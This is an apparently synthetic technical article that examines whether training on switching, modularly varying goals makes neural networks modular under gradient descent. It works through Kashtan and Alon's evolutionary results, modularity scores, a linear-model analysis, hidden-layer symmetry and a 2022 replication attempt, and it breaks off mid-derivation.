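# Does training on switching goals make neural networks modular? Gradient-descent tests of modularly varying goals

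## The original experiments and what a replication has to show

A network is modular when its units fall into groups, or modules, whose members interact strongly with one another and weakly with everything outside the group. Many biological networks are modular, from gene regulation to the brain, but computer searches for a network that performs some function rarely produce a modular one. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) explain that non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually score better. Even a search that starts from a modular design soon moves to non-modular ones, because at least one of the many possible links between modules nearly always improves the score.

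In 2005 Kashtan and Alon, of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, reported a way round this in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. They ran simulated evolution and kept switching between goals that combine the same parts, called subgoals, in different ways. Similarly, an animal that moves to a new habitat still has to eat, breathe and move, but its food is different. This method is called modularly varying goals. It produced modular networks, while the control condition, in which the goal stayed fixed, did not.

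People now usually train neural networks with gradient descent rather than simulated evolution. Gradient descent changes a network in a quite different way, so switching goals may not have the same effect. The question has interested people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. *Evolution of Modularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, introduced many of them to the 2005 result, which it summarized as modularity in a system evolving to match modularity in its environment. In 2022 another post there proposed ten experiments on modularity for readers to run.

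### Logic circuits and a small retina

Kashtan and Alon worked with two model systems. One was a circuit of NAND gates, which output false only when both inputs are true and can be combined to build any logical function. The circuit has four inputs, x, y, w and z, and one output. One goal is (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The other goal has OR in place of AND. A circuit's fitness is the fraction of the 16 possible inputs for which it gives the right output. The two goals disagree on 8 of the 16, so a perfect circuit for one goal scores only one half on the other. But a designer could convert one circuit into the other with little change, because both goals need the same two XOR parts and differ only in the part that joins them.

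With a fixed goal, evolution typically produced a compact circuit without separable parts; the example that Kashtan and colleagues print has ten gates. In the other condition, the goal switched every 20 generations (the switching interval). The typical circuit was then slightly larger, with eleven gates in the printed example, and had three modules. Two compute XOR, and the third computes AND or OR, depending on the current goal. After each switch, evolution rewired a few connections.

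Twenty generations is short compared with the length of these simulations. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) ran circuits of the same kind for 100,000 generations, long enough for 5,000 switches. They also obtained modular circuits when they kept the joining function and replaced one XOR with its opposite, EQ, which is true when its inputs are equal.

The other model system was a small neural network, in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the result through a threshold-like function to the next layer. Its input is a toy retina of four by two black-or-white pixels, which gives 256 possible patterns. Each half of the retina may contain an "object", meaning one of a set of target patterns, and the sets for left and right differ slightly. One goal is to output true when both halves contain an object, and the other is to output true when at least one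 half does. Kashtan and Alon evolved a population of 600 networks in several sub-populations, and every ten generations they copied the 50 best networks of each into the others. A modular solution to the retina task has one group of units for the left half and another for the right, and the two groups join near the output.

### How to measure modularity

Structural modularity concerns the connections: how far they concentrate inside groups. Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced the usual score for it, Q, which subtracts the share of connections that chance would put inside the modules from the share that actually lies there:

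$$Q=\sum_{s}\left[\frac{w_s}{W}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2W}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The sum runs over the modules *s*. *W* is the total weight of connections in the network, and *w<sub>s</sub>* is the weight of those with both ends in module *s*. *d<sub>s</sub>* is the total weight of the connections touching each unit, summed over the units in module *s*. The squared term is the share of weight that would fall inside the module if connections joined units at random while each unit kept the same total connection weight. Without this subtraction, a single module containing the whole network would get the maximum score.

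If every connection has weight 1, the formula reduces to Newman and Girvan's original count of edges. The weighted form, which *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) applies to research literature, suits trained neural networks better because their connections differ so much in strength. An experimenter first has to make negative weights positive, for instance by taking absolute values.

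Q scores one particular division of a network into modules, so in practice an algorithm searches for the division with the highest Q. A value of 0 means no more grouping than chance. Newman and Girvan found that networks with clear groups typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. The maximum for *g* modules of equal size is 1 − 1/*g* (Béna and Goodman, 2021, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*), so two equal modules can reach at most 0.5 and ten can reach 0.9. According to *Quality functions in community detection* (2007), the highest attainable Q also tends to increase with network size, and even random networks can reach very high values through fluctuations alone.

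For this reason Kashtan and Alon used a normalised score:

$$Q_m=\frac{Q-Q_{\mathrm{rand}}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\mathrm{rand}}}$$

Here *Q* is the score of the network under study. *Q*<sub>rand</sub> is the average score of randomised networks in which every unit keeps its number of connections. *Q*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible score for a network with those same numbers of connections. A *Q<sub>m</sub>* of 0 means the network is as modular as the average randomised network, and 1 means it is as modular as possible. A *Q* from one study cannot be compared directly with a *Q<sub>m</sub>* from another because they are on different scales.

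Functional modularity concerns what the units do. An experimenter can look at what the units respond to, or remove some of them and see which abilities suffer. The strictest test is double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) calls the relation between structural and functional modules unclear, and there is direct evidence that structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two dense modules, varied the number of links between them, and gave each module its own handwritten digit to recognise. Even with Q above 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5, the modules specialised only weakly in their own digits.

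The opposite case also occurs. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied recurrent networks, which feed their activity back in at the next time step, trained on eleven cognitive tasks. In one type of network, removing selected units produced no double dissociation between two unrelated tasks, but removing subspaces (patterns of joint activity spread across many units) did.

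### Connection cost

A connection cost can also make networks modular, without varying goals. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) kept the retina goal fixed and penalised the summed squared length of all connections. After 25,000 generations, the median Q over 50 runs was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. The best division into two modules put the left and right pixels on different sides in 56 per cent of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The modular networks also adapted faster when the goal changed from AND to OR, taking a median of 3 generations against 65.

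In the same experiments, varying goals without a connection cost raised Q from 0.18 to roughly 0.4 at the most favourable switching rate. This is about the level that a connection cost produced under a fixed goal. Combining varying goals with a connection cost raised Q further.

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity, and found perfect solutions to the retina task at both high and low modularity. Selection for performance alone therefore doesn't favor modular networks, and some further pressure is needed. Gradient-descent training routinely penalizes large weights, which can act somewhat like a connection cost, so a replication needs exactly the same penalty in its fixed-goal control as in its switching-goal runs.

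The original effect is also less reliable than the 2005 result suggests. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, note that it appears only at certain switching frequencies and has not appeared in some other types of network. A 2022 replication attempt also failed. A null result under gradient descent is therefore hard to attribute to gradient descent unless evolution produces modularity on the same task and network.

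### From evolution to gradient descent

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random networks. It scores each one on the goal, makes more copies of the better ones, changes the copies at random, and repeats this for thousands of generations. Gradient descent normally works on a single network. It computes the error on some examples, then uses backpropagation, which works from the output layer towards the input, to find how a tiny change in each weight would alter that error. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

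Random mutation alone is not the important difference between evolution and gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that slightly mutating all the weights of a single network, then accepting or rejecting the result according to the change in error, is equivalent to gradient descent plus random noise in the limit of small mutations. But the proof does not cover populations or mutations that add and remove connections, and Kashtan and Alon's networks evolved with both.

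A population matters because its members compete. When the goal switches, some variants may already be close to a solution for the new goal, and their descendants take over. Repeated switching can therefore favour lineages that lie near solutions to every goal. Parter and colleagues found this in their circuits, where one or two mutations were usually enough to move from one goal to the next. Gradient descent trains a single network, and nothing selects it for how easily it will adapt later. Its weights change to reduce the error on the current goal, even when this destroys something useful for the previous one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

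Evolutionary algorithms and gradient descent also differ in step size. Clune and colleagues, whose mutation scheme closely followed Kashtan and Alon's, allowed only the weights −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a single mutation could create or delete a connection. Gradient descent needs many small steps to make the same change. It is unclear how much this matters, because Clune and colleagues report qualitatively the same main results with real-valued weights and Gaussian mutations.

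A network trained by gradient descent usually starts with every possible connection between neighbouring layers, and ordinary training rarely brings a weight to exactly zero. If connections are simply counted, the network looks fully connected whatever it has learned, so the modularity score has to use the weights or ignore those below some threshold. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) suggests that the form of the weight changes matters too. In its simulations with a fixed modular goal, mutations that multiplied a weight by a random number led to modular structure, because small weights changed little and stayed small. Mutations that added a random number generally did not. Gradient descent also adds to weights, but its increments are not random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

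### Five claims to test

The evolutionary work contains several claims that a replication can test separately:

1. Varying goals lead to higher modularity than a fixed goal does. The comparison needs the same network, penalties and score in both conditions.
2. The modules match the subgoals. On the retina task, one module should handle the left half of the picture and another the right.
3. Networks adapt faster after a switch. Parter and colleagues found that circuits with a history of varying goals often adapted within a single generation, while fixed-goal circuits took about a dozen times as many generations as they did.
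4. Modularity decays when switching stops. Kashtan and colleagues describe this loss in evolutionary simulations that start from a modular solution, and derive it in their linear model.
5. Unrelated goals have no such effect. Kashtan and colleagues report that switching between random, non-modular goals usually confused evolution and produced no modular structure.

Claim 3 is easy to confuse with another finding from the same group, that evolution reaches its first perfect solution sooner under varying goals than under a fixed goal, and that the advantage is larger on harder goals. That speed-up covers the whole run from a random start, and a network can recover quickly from a switch even if varying goals didn't shorten the run.

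A study may support one of the five claims but not another. Clune and colleagues gave their networks a version of the retina task with no left and right subgoals, in which the answer depended on all eight pixels together. Connection cost raised Q there too, though less than on the modular task, so a high Q does not establish that the modules match anything in the problem. Fast adaptation is equally weak evidence for modules, because a gradient-trained network could mix left and right throughout its hidden layers and still recover quickly from a change between AND and OR, if adjusting a few output weights were enough. Even together, the first three claims would not show that shared subgoals are responsible, since any regular disturbance of training might have the same effect. To rule that out, an experiment needs a further condition in which the goals switch just as often but share no subgoals.

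## Gradient descent on alternating goals in a linear model

Kashtan and colleagues built their linear model to explain the evolutionary simulations, but its learning rule is ordinary gradient descent. This makes it the simplest case of a gradient-trained network with switching goals, and a reader can work through it by hand.

The network is a single matrix $A$ with no hidden layer. It turns an input vector $v$ of $N$ numbers into an output vector $Av$ of the same length. A goal is a list of $k$ input vectors, each with its correct output. If the inputs form the columns of a matrix $V$ and the correct outputs form the columns of $U$, the network meets the goal when $AV=U$. Because $k$ is less than $N$, each goal has infinitely many solutions, as it would in a larger network.

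A matrix is modular if it is block-diagonal, meaning its inputs and outputs fall into groups and each output depends only on the inputs in its own group. A goal is modular if some block-diagonal matrix satisfies it.

### The update rule

Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2011), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, write out the fitness function of the model:

$$F(A)=F_0-\varepsilon\|A\|^2-\|AV-U\|^2$$

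Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries and $F_0$ is a constant. The last term is the squared error on the goal. The middle term is a small cost on large weights, with $\varepsilon$ much less than 1. Each weight changes in proportion to the slope of $F$, which Kashtan and colleagues call hill climbing. Climbing $F$ is the same as descending the squared error plus an L2 penalty (a penalty on the sum of squared weights) of size $\varepsilon$. With a learning rate $\alpha$, one step is

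$$A\leftarrow A-2\alpha\left[(AV-U)V^{\mathsf T}+\varepsilon A\right]$$

Each row of $A$ produces one output, so the rows learn independently. For small steps, the eigenvalues of $2(VV^{\mathsf T}+\varepsilon I)$ set the speed at which a row approaches its final value. If the $k$ inputs are linearly independent, $VV^{\mathsf T}$ has $k$ positive eigenvalues and $N-k$ zeros, so a row converges quickly, at a rate of order one, in $k$ directions and slowly, at a rate of $2\varepsilon$, in the other $N-k$. Movement in the fast directions changes the outputs on the current goal. The slow directions run along the set of solutions, where the error stays at zero and only the penalty has any effect.

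The smallest example has two inputs, two outputs and one input-output pair per goal. Goal 1 is to map (1, 1) to (1, 1). The first row of $A$, $(a,b)$, meets this goal whenever $a+b=1$, which is a line in the plane of possible rows. The two rates are $2(2+\varepsilon)$ across this line and $2\varepsilon$ along it. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the row halves its distance to the line in 0.17 units of time, but takes about 35 units to halve its remaining distance along the line.

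Under a fixed goal 1, the first row ends at the point on the line with the smallest weights, $a=b=1/(2+\varepsilon)$, or almost exactly (0.5, 0.5). The second row ends there too, so both outputs depend equally on both inputs. The identity matrix, which connects each input only to its own output, also meets the goal, but its squared weights add up to 2, compared with 1 for the mixed matrix. Kashtan and colleagues prove that under a fixed goal the modular solution also scores worse than a non-modular one in higher dimensions.

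An L2 penalty works against modularity here because it is lower for many small weights than for a few large ones. A penalty on the number of connections would favour the identity matrix, which has two connections instead of four.

### Alternating between two goals

Goal 2 is to map (1, −1) to (1, −1). The first row satisfies it whenever $a-b=1$. This line crosses the line for Goal 1 at a right angle at the point (1, 0), which is the first row of the identity matrix.

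Suppose training starts from zero weights and stays on each goal until the error vanishes, but not long enough for the weak penalty to move the weights along the line. The error gradient for goal 1 is a multiple of its input (1, 1), so the first row moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The gradient for goal 2 is a multiple of (1, −1), so the row then moves to (1, 0). The second row moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (0, 1). After one round on each goal, the network is the identity matrix.

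Learning goal 2 does not disturb goal 1, because a move along (1, −1) leaves the sum $a+b$ unchanged. Kashtan and colleagues call this a memory of the previous goal. Neither goal alone specifies the modular matrix, but the weights still satisfy the first goal's condition while they learn to satisfy the second's.

Each move is a projection, meaning that it takes the row to the nearest point on the current line. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) use the general form of this fact in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* When a linear model has more weights than a task can determine, unpenalised gradient descent run to convergence ends at the solution nearest to where it started. Training on two tasks in turn is therefore the method of alternating projections, a long-studied way to find a point shared by several sets. It works here only if such a point exists,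 meaning that one matrix meets both goals.

### Inputs that are not orthogonal

The modular answer appears after two rounds only because the two inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal. Suppose that goal 2 is instead to map (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.5). The identity matrix still meets both goals, but the lines now cross at an angle of about 18 degrees. The first row then moves as follows:

| Round | Goal trained | Row if goal 2 has input (1, −1) | Row if goal 2 has input (1, 0.5) |
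|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.6) |
| 3 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| 4 | 2 | (1, 0) | (0.73, 0.54) |
| 5 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.595, 0.405) |

Each time training returns to goal 1, the unwanted second weight is only 10 per cent smaller than it was the time before. The weight takes 45 rounds to fall below 0.05.

Evron and colleagues give the general rate. If $w_k$ is the weight vector after $k$ rounds, $k$ being even, and $w^*$ is the smallest weight vector that solves both tasks, then

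$$\|w_k-w^*\|^2\le(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\,\|w^*\|^2$$

where $\theta$ is the smallest non-zero angle between the two sets of solutions. At a right angle the bound is zero after two rounds. As the angle shrinks, convergence becomes arbitrarily slow.

This slowness is hard to see in the network's performance. After round 1 in the table, the first output for the input (1, 0.5) is already 0.75, and the correct value is 1. Evron and colleagues prove that for two alternating tasks, whatever the angle, the average error on tasks already seen, which they call forgetting, falls at least as fast as about $1/(2e(k-1))$. After 20 rounds it is at most about 0.01, compared with at most 1 for an untrained network. A network can therefore do well on both goals while its weights are still far from the modular solution. An experimenter who stops training when the error is low may stop too early to see any modules.

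### Larger matrices

Kashtan and colleagues describe the two-dimensional case as degenerate, since a diagonal matrix can meet any single goal in it. Their main example has three inputs and three outputs, with two input-output pairs per goal. Each row again has a line of solutions, but now in three-dimensional space. Two goals share this block-diagonal solution:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

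Under a fixed goal, the network converged slowly to a non-modular matrix whose squared weights add up to 3.7, compared with 5 for the block-diagonal matrix. When the goal alternated, it converged quickly to the block-diagonal matrix. Another example, with six inputs, also ended with a block structure. Genetic algorithms gave similar results to gradient descent.

In general, switching removes all the slow directions if the goals together contain at least $N$ linearly independent inputs. The convergence time is then of order one instead of order $1/\varepsilon$. Kashtan and colleagues call the ratio of the fixed-goal time to the switching time the speed-up, and here it grows in proportion to the fixed-goal time. In the logic circuits it grew more slowly, roughly as the fixed-goal time to the power 0.7.

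However, the speed-up in the linear model differs from the one in the circuits, which is measured by the time evolution takes to first find a perfect solution. In the linear model, the error under a fixed goal also vanishes in a time of order one, and the longer time of $1/\varepsilon$ is needed only to find the smallest weights among the perfect solutions. A network that starts with zero weights does not need that time, because it goes straight to (0.5, 0.5). The model therefore does not show that switching helps gradient descent solve a task sooner.

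### Switching intervals and the end of switching

The switching interval can vary widely in this model, up to a limit of about $1/\varepsilon$. If goal 2 lasts much longer than that, the first row reaches (1, 0) and then drifts along the line of goal 2 solutions to the smallest one, (0.5, −0.5). The next switch returns it to (1, 0), and it then drifts towards (0.5, 0.5).

There is no lower limit when the goals share an exact solution. The goals also don't need equal time. If goal 1 is in force for a fraction $p$ of the time and switching is fast, the two rates are $2(2p+\varepsilon)$ and $2(2(1-p)+\varepsilon)$. Both stay large unless one goal gets almost no time.

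The goals do not have to follow a fixed order either. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, a 2025 paper on learning linear tasks in sequence, proves that forgetting vanishes under random task orders even if no task repeats, provided one set of weights solves them all. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) improves the bound on forgetting to order $1/k$ after $k$ randomly drawn tasks. In a linear model, randomly sampled goals should therefore work as well as two alternating goals, though deep networks may respond differently to the schedule.

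Kashtan and colleagues also tried goals with slightly different modules. In one example, the first weight had to be 1 for one goal and 1.1 for the other, while the remaining block stayed the same. The network quickly became modular, then moved from one block-diagonal matrix to the other after each switch. Here the interval between switches has a lower limit, because the weights need time to move between the two solutions.

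Modularity decays when switching stops. If the first row is at (1, 0) and goal 1 then stays in force, the second weight grows as

$$b(t)=\tfrac12\left(1-e^{-2\varepsilon t}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it reaches 0.25, half its final value, after about 35 units of time. The penalty alone causes this decay. Without a penalty, (1, 0) is a perfect solution with zero gradient, so the weights stay there. If an experiment finds no decay after the last switch, the reason may simply be that it left out the weight penalty or stopped too soon.

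### Random goals

Switching between random goals fails in the three-dimensional model because two random lines in space almost never meet. In the pair of goals that Kashtan and colleagues plot, goal 1 requires the first output to be 0 for the input (−2.5, 1, 1), and goal 2 requires it to be 1.1 for the input (1.1, 1, 1). Subtracting one equation from the other gives a first weight of 0.31. The same method gives 0.5 for the two remaining input-output pairs, so no first row of weights can satisfy all four conditions.

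In the simulation, the weights hovered near where the two lines come closest, and the network met neither goal well. If each goal lasted long enough for the error to vanish, the weights would instead move back and forth between the two nearest points, one on each line. The network would then solve each goal in turn and lose that solution after the next switch.

The modular goals in this comparison have both block structure and a common solution, and the random goals have neither. The failure of random goals is therefore not evidence that block structure matters to the learning process.

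### Where the modularity comes from

A better comparison uses goals that share a non-modular solution. Keep goal 2 as the map from (1, −1) to (1, −1), but let goal 1 map (1, 1) to (3, 3). The first row must now satisfy $a+b=3$ and $a-b=1$. Training moves it from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) and then to (2, 1). The second row ends at (1, 2), so the whole matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

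The network reaches a shared solution just as fast as before, in two rounds, but that solution is not modular. Each goal still has its own diagonal solution, with 3s on the diagonal for goal 1 and 1s for goal 2, but no diagonal solution satisfies both. Kashtan and colleagues note that, in general, if non-modular goals share a solution, switching between them leads rapidly to it.

In the linear model, gradient descent on alternating goals converges to a solution that the goals share. The solution is modular when the experimenter builds the goals from a modular matrix. Lorenz and colleagues discuss this line of work under the heading "templated modularity", which fits the linear model well. Kashtan and colleagues prove that the blocks in the learned matrix match the blocks of correlation between the goals' inputs and outputs.

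Alternation over time is not essential either. When the goal switches quickly, the weights barely move between switches, and their overall movement follows the average of the two gradients. This is the same as joint training, in which the network learns from the pooled data of both goals. For the first row in the original example, the pooled loss is

$$\tfrac12\left[(a+b-1)^2+(a-b-1)^2\right]+\varepsilon(a^2+b^2)=(a-1)^2+b^2+\varepsilon(a^2+b^2)$$

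Its minimum is at $a=1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $b=0$. Joint training therefore finds the modular answer with no switching at all.

The pooled loss also shows why the angle between the inputs matters when there is a penalty. With $\varepsilon=0.04$, the orthogonal inputs give a final row of (0.96, 0). If goal 2 has the input (1, 0.5) instead, the final row is (0.79, 0.23), and more training does not remove the unwanted weight. When the goals are similar, nearby mixed rows fit the data almost as well as the modular row, so even a small penalty shifts the final row towards a mixed one.

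Alternation can still be faster than pooling. *Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces* (2023) shows that a full cycle of alternating projections multiplies the distance to the common solution by $\cos^2\theta$ in the long run, while a step that averages the two projections multiplies it by $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos\theta$. In the 18-degree example these factors are 0.9 and 0.974, so averaging needs about four times as many steps. Which method is faster can also depend on the starting point and on the other angles between the subspaces. Both methods approach a common solution, so the difference in speed is no reason to expect more modularity from switching.

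Joint training is harder to compare with the original 2005 experiments, because no fixed circuit can meet both logic-circuit goals, which require different outputs for half of the inputs. On the retina task, AND and OR conflict whenever only one half of the picture contains an object. The linear model can solve its goals simultaneously, which Kashtan and colleagues list as a limitation. Their version with slightly different modules is closer to the 2005 experiments, because its weights have to change at each switch. But its two solutions are so close together that joint training would also settle near them, on an almost modular compromise. The linear model therefore provides little evidence about the case in which a network must keep some parts and rewire others.

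### Adding a hidden layer

The argument so far applies to a single matrix, in which each weight connects an input directly to an output. In a network with a hidden layer, the weights multiply one another. As a result, the network may not reach the shared solution, and even if it does, its hidden units may still mix the subgoals.

Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, prove the first point with a model that has only four parameters:

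$$f(x)=(u_1^2-v_1^2)\,x_1+(u_2^2-v_2^2)\,x_2$$

Each of the two tasks has a single example. The inputs are close to (1/9, 1) and (1/9, −1), and the output must be at least 1 for both. A large positive weight on the first coordinate solves both tasks. But training starts from zero, and the smallest change that solves the first task is to raise the weight on the second coordinate, while the smallest change that solves the second task is to lower it. Alternating between the tasks therefore moves this weight up and down forever, while the weight on the first coordinate stays at zero.

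Schliserman and colleagues analyze training that solves each task completely, with a vanishingly weak penalty on distance from the previous weights. Under this procedure, a model that was linear in its weights would converge to a shared solution. For networks like this one, they can guarantee convergence only if training starts close enough to a shared solution.

Now suppose that the network does reach the shared solution. Let $W_1$ be the weights from the inputs to the hidden units and $W_2$ the weights from the hidden units to the outputs, with no nonlinearity, so that $A=W_2W_1$. For any invertible matrix $R$,

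$$(W_2R^{-1})(RW_1)=W_2W_1=A$$

The two networks compute the same outputs for every input, so they have the same error on every goal. Switching goals can determine $A$ but not how the hidden units divide the computation.

An L2 penalty removes only part of this freedom. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, studied linear networks that reproduce their input through a hidden layer. They showed that a penalty on both layers reduces the possible choices of $R$ from all invertible matrices to the orthogonal ones, the rotations and reflections, which leave the sum of squared weights unchanged. If the product must be the identity matrix, the pairs with the smallest total penalty are exactly $W_1=R$ and $W_2=R^{\mathsf T}$, for every orthogonal $R$. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, describe the same rotations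 between the layers of linear networks of any depth. The penalised problem has a single best product for almost every target matrix, and the total squared weight of each layer is fixed, according to *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026), but the rotations remain free.

The two-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Suppose that switching has made the product $A$ equal to the identity matrix. One network with this product has the identity matrix in both layers. It consists of two separate chains, each running from one input through one hidden unit to one output. Another network rotates the hidden layer by 45 degrees:

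$$W_1=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=W_1^{\mathsf T}$$

In the second network, both inputs feed both hidden units, and both hidden units feed both outputs, all with weights of the same size. This network has the same outputs and penalty as the first. But Q, computed from the absolute weights, is 0.5 for the first network, the maximum for two equal modules, and 0 for the second.

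Training does not favour the first network over the second. If $D$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the product $A$, then the gradients for the two layers are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1}=W_2^{\mathsf T}D+2\varepsilon W_1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2}=DW_1^{\mathsf T}+2\varepsilon W_2$$

If $W_1$ is replaced by $RW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2R^{\mathsf T}$, with $R$ orthogonal, $D$ stays the same and both gradients rotate in the same way as the weights. A network that starts from rotated weights therefore stays a rotated copy of the original throughout training, for any goals and any switching schedule. If the initial weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, every rotation of them is equally likely, and so is every rotation of the trained hidden layer. Switching may still change the modularity score, because it changes $A$, but it does not make the hidden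 units tend to line up with the subgoals.

In evolutionary simulations too, a network can compute a modular function without having modular layers. Friedlander and colleagues evolved two matrices whose product had to equal a fixed goal matrix. When that goal was the identity matrix, any invertible matrix paired with its inverse was a perfect solution, and a randomly chosen solution had zero probability of being exactly modular. Additive mutations led to non-modular pairs, and only multiplicative mutations made both matrices diagonal.

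Some common ingredients of training do break the rotational symmetry. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) notes that a penalty on absolute weights stays the same when hidden units swap places but not under a general rotation. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) shows that randomly switching off units during training also breaks the symmetry. A nonlinearity such as ReLU breaks it too, because it sets negative values to zero in each hidden unit separately, so rotating the layer before this step changes the outputs. Breaking the symmetry makes some arrangements of the hidden units better than others, but the better ones need not be modular.

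## Feedforward networks on the retina task and on pairs of digits

A linear network cannot solve the retina task, because recognising the objects requires nonlinear hidden units. Kashtan and Alon used a feedforward network, in which signals pass from input to output without loops. The best-known attempt to repeat their retina experiment also used evolution, and the closest test with gradient descent is a small one on pictures of two digits.

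### The 2022 replication attempt

In *Selection Theorems*, CallumMcDougall (2022) introduces a series of posts on modularity written with Avery and Lucius Bushnaq. The project began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, where small teams do part-time research on AI safety, and continued with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The team's mentor was John Wentworth, who wrote *Evolution of Modularity*. One of the team's first tasks was to try to repeat the result described there.

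The experiment left out the logic circuits and used the retina task, which was simpler to program. An evolutionary algorithm searched for networks of fewer than twenty units that recognise the left and right objects. The goal was always AND in one condition and switched between AND and OR every few training cycles in the other.

The networks were non-modular in both conditions. The result for varying goals conflicts with the 2005 paper, but the result for the fixed goal agrees with it. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) also notes that evolution tends to produce non-modular networks for the retina problem, even though dividing the problem into parts could help.

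The team chose the parents of each new generation by a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon had used in the original algorithm. They tried several such rules, as well as different mutation rates and population sizes, and the networks stayed non-modular. They still called their conclusion tentative and planned a more exact replication.

They also argued that an effect as general as the 2005 paper suggests should not depend on details like these. This is a good argument against a general effect but a weaker one against the original finding. Ellefsen and colleagues had already noted that the effect appears only at certain switching frequencies, and the team does not list the switching interval among the settings it varied. The selection rule could also matter, since it affects how many variants suited to OR survive while the goal is AND.

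The team used evolutionary search throughout, so they did not test gradient descent. Their result does make the original effect look fragile, which makes it seem less likely that gradient descent would reproduce it. In June 2022 the team asked readers to repeat the logic-circuit experiment as well, and said that Kashtan still had the original code and was happy to share it. The idea has remained popular. LessWrong's *Modularity* topic page, last edited in February 2025, still describes modularly varying goals as the most notable theory of why evolution produces modules.

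The team also ran retina experiments to test whether modular solutions lie in broader minima, where the error rises more slowly as the weights move away from the solution. They reported that this seemed to hold in simple networks, but gave no numbers. Many researchers think that training on small random batches favours broad minima. If they are right and modular solutions are broader, gradient descent might lean towards modular solutions even under a fixed goal. However, modular solutions are not always broader. In a two-layer linear network, rotating the hidden layer leaves the curvature of the error unchanged, so the mixed solutions are exactly as broad as the modular one.

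### Two explanations for the failure

The team had expected varying goals to favour modularity because a modular network has fewer weights to change after a switch, whereas a non-modular one might have to change nearly all of them. They called a switch modular if two networks exist, one good at each goal, whose weights are identical outside a single module. If that module contains a tenth of the weights, the search for a solution to the new goal has only a tenth as many dimensions.

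A reader pointed out that this definition is too broad. Suppose a tenth of a network's weights are enough to compute either goal. The network can then use those weights for the current goal and leave the rest idle, so any two goals count as a modular switch, even if they are unrelated. The team agreed that this was a problem.

The argument also does not account for non-modular networks that happen to need even less change than a modular one. This became the team's first explanation for their result. When the same two goals alternate repeatedly, evolution may select networks tuned to that one switch. A modular network would cope well with many different switches, but it need not be the best at this one. The explanation fits Clune and colleagues' finding that modular networks adapted faster when the goal changed from AND to OR. Their networks had evolved under a fixed goal and went through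 the switch only once, so they could not have become tuned to it.

The other explanation is that the team's search could not reach modular solutions, even if the goals favoured them. The team planned to test this by adding a connection cost to the same program, replicating the experiments of Clune and colleagues. If the networks then become modular, the search can reach such solutions, and the failure must have another cause.

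Neither the tuning explanation nor the original argument carries over directly to gradient descent. Tuning by selection needs competing networks, which gradient descent lacks, although gradient descent can reach a similar result. In the linear model, when two goals have no common solution, the weights move back and forth between two solutions, one for each goal, that are as close together as possible. These solutions suit that particular switch but need not be modular. A deep network may not find the closest pair, but that is no reason to expect it to find a modular one.

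The argument from the number of dimensions is also weaker, because backpropagation computes the slope for every weight in one pass. Near a solution, the speed of gradient descent depends on the condition number, which is the ratio of the error's steepest curvature to its shallowest. The team guessed that this number grows between $\sqrt{D}$ and $D$ with the number of weights $D$. If so, a module with a tenth of the weights would adapt about three to ten times as fast as the whole network, as long as gradient descent changed only that module.

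But gradient descent changes other weights as well. Let $L$ be 1 if the left half contains an object and 0 if it does not, and let $R$ be the same for the right half. Suppose that a perfectly modular network has a detector for each, and that its output depends on

$$s=L+R-\theta$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold. The network answers "true" when $s$ is positive. After a switch from AND to OR, a picture with an object only on the right should count as true, but $s$ is too low. The slopes of the error $E$ are

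$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial\theta}=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial s},\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial L}=\frac{\partial E}{\partial s}$$

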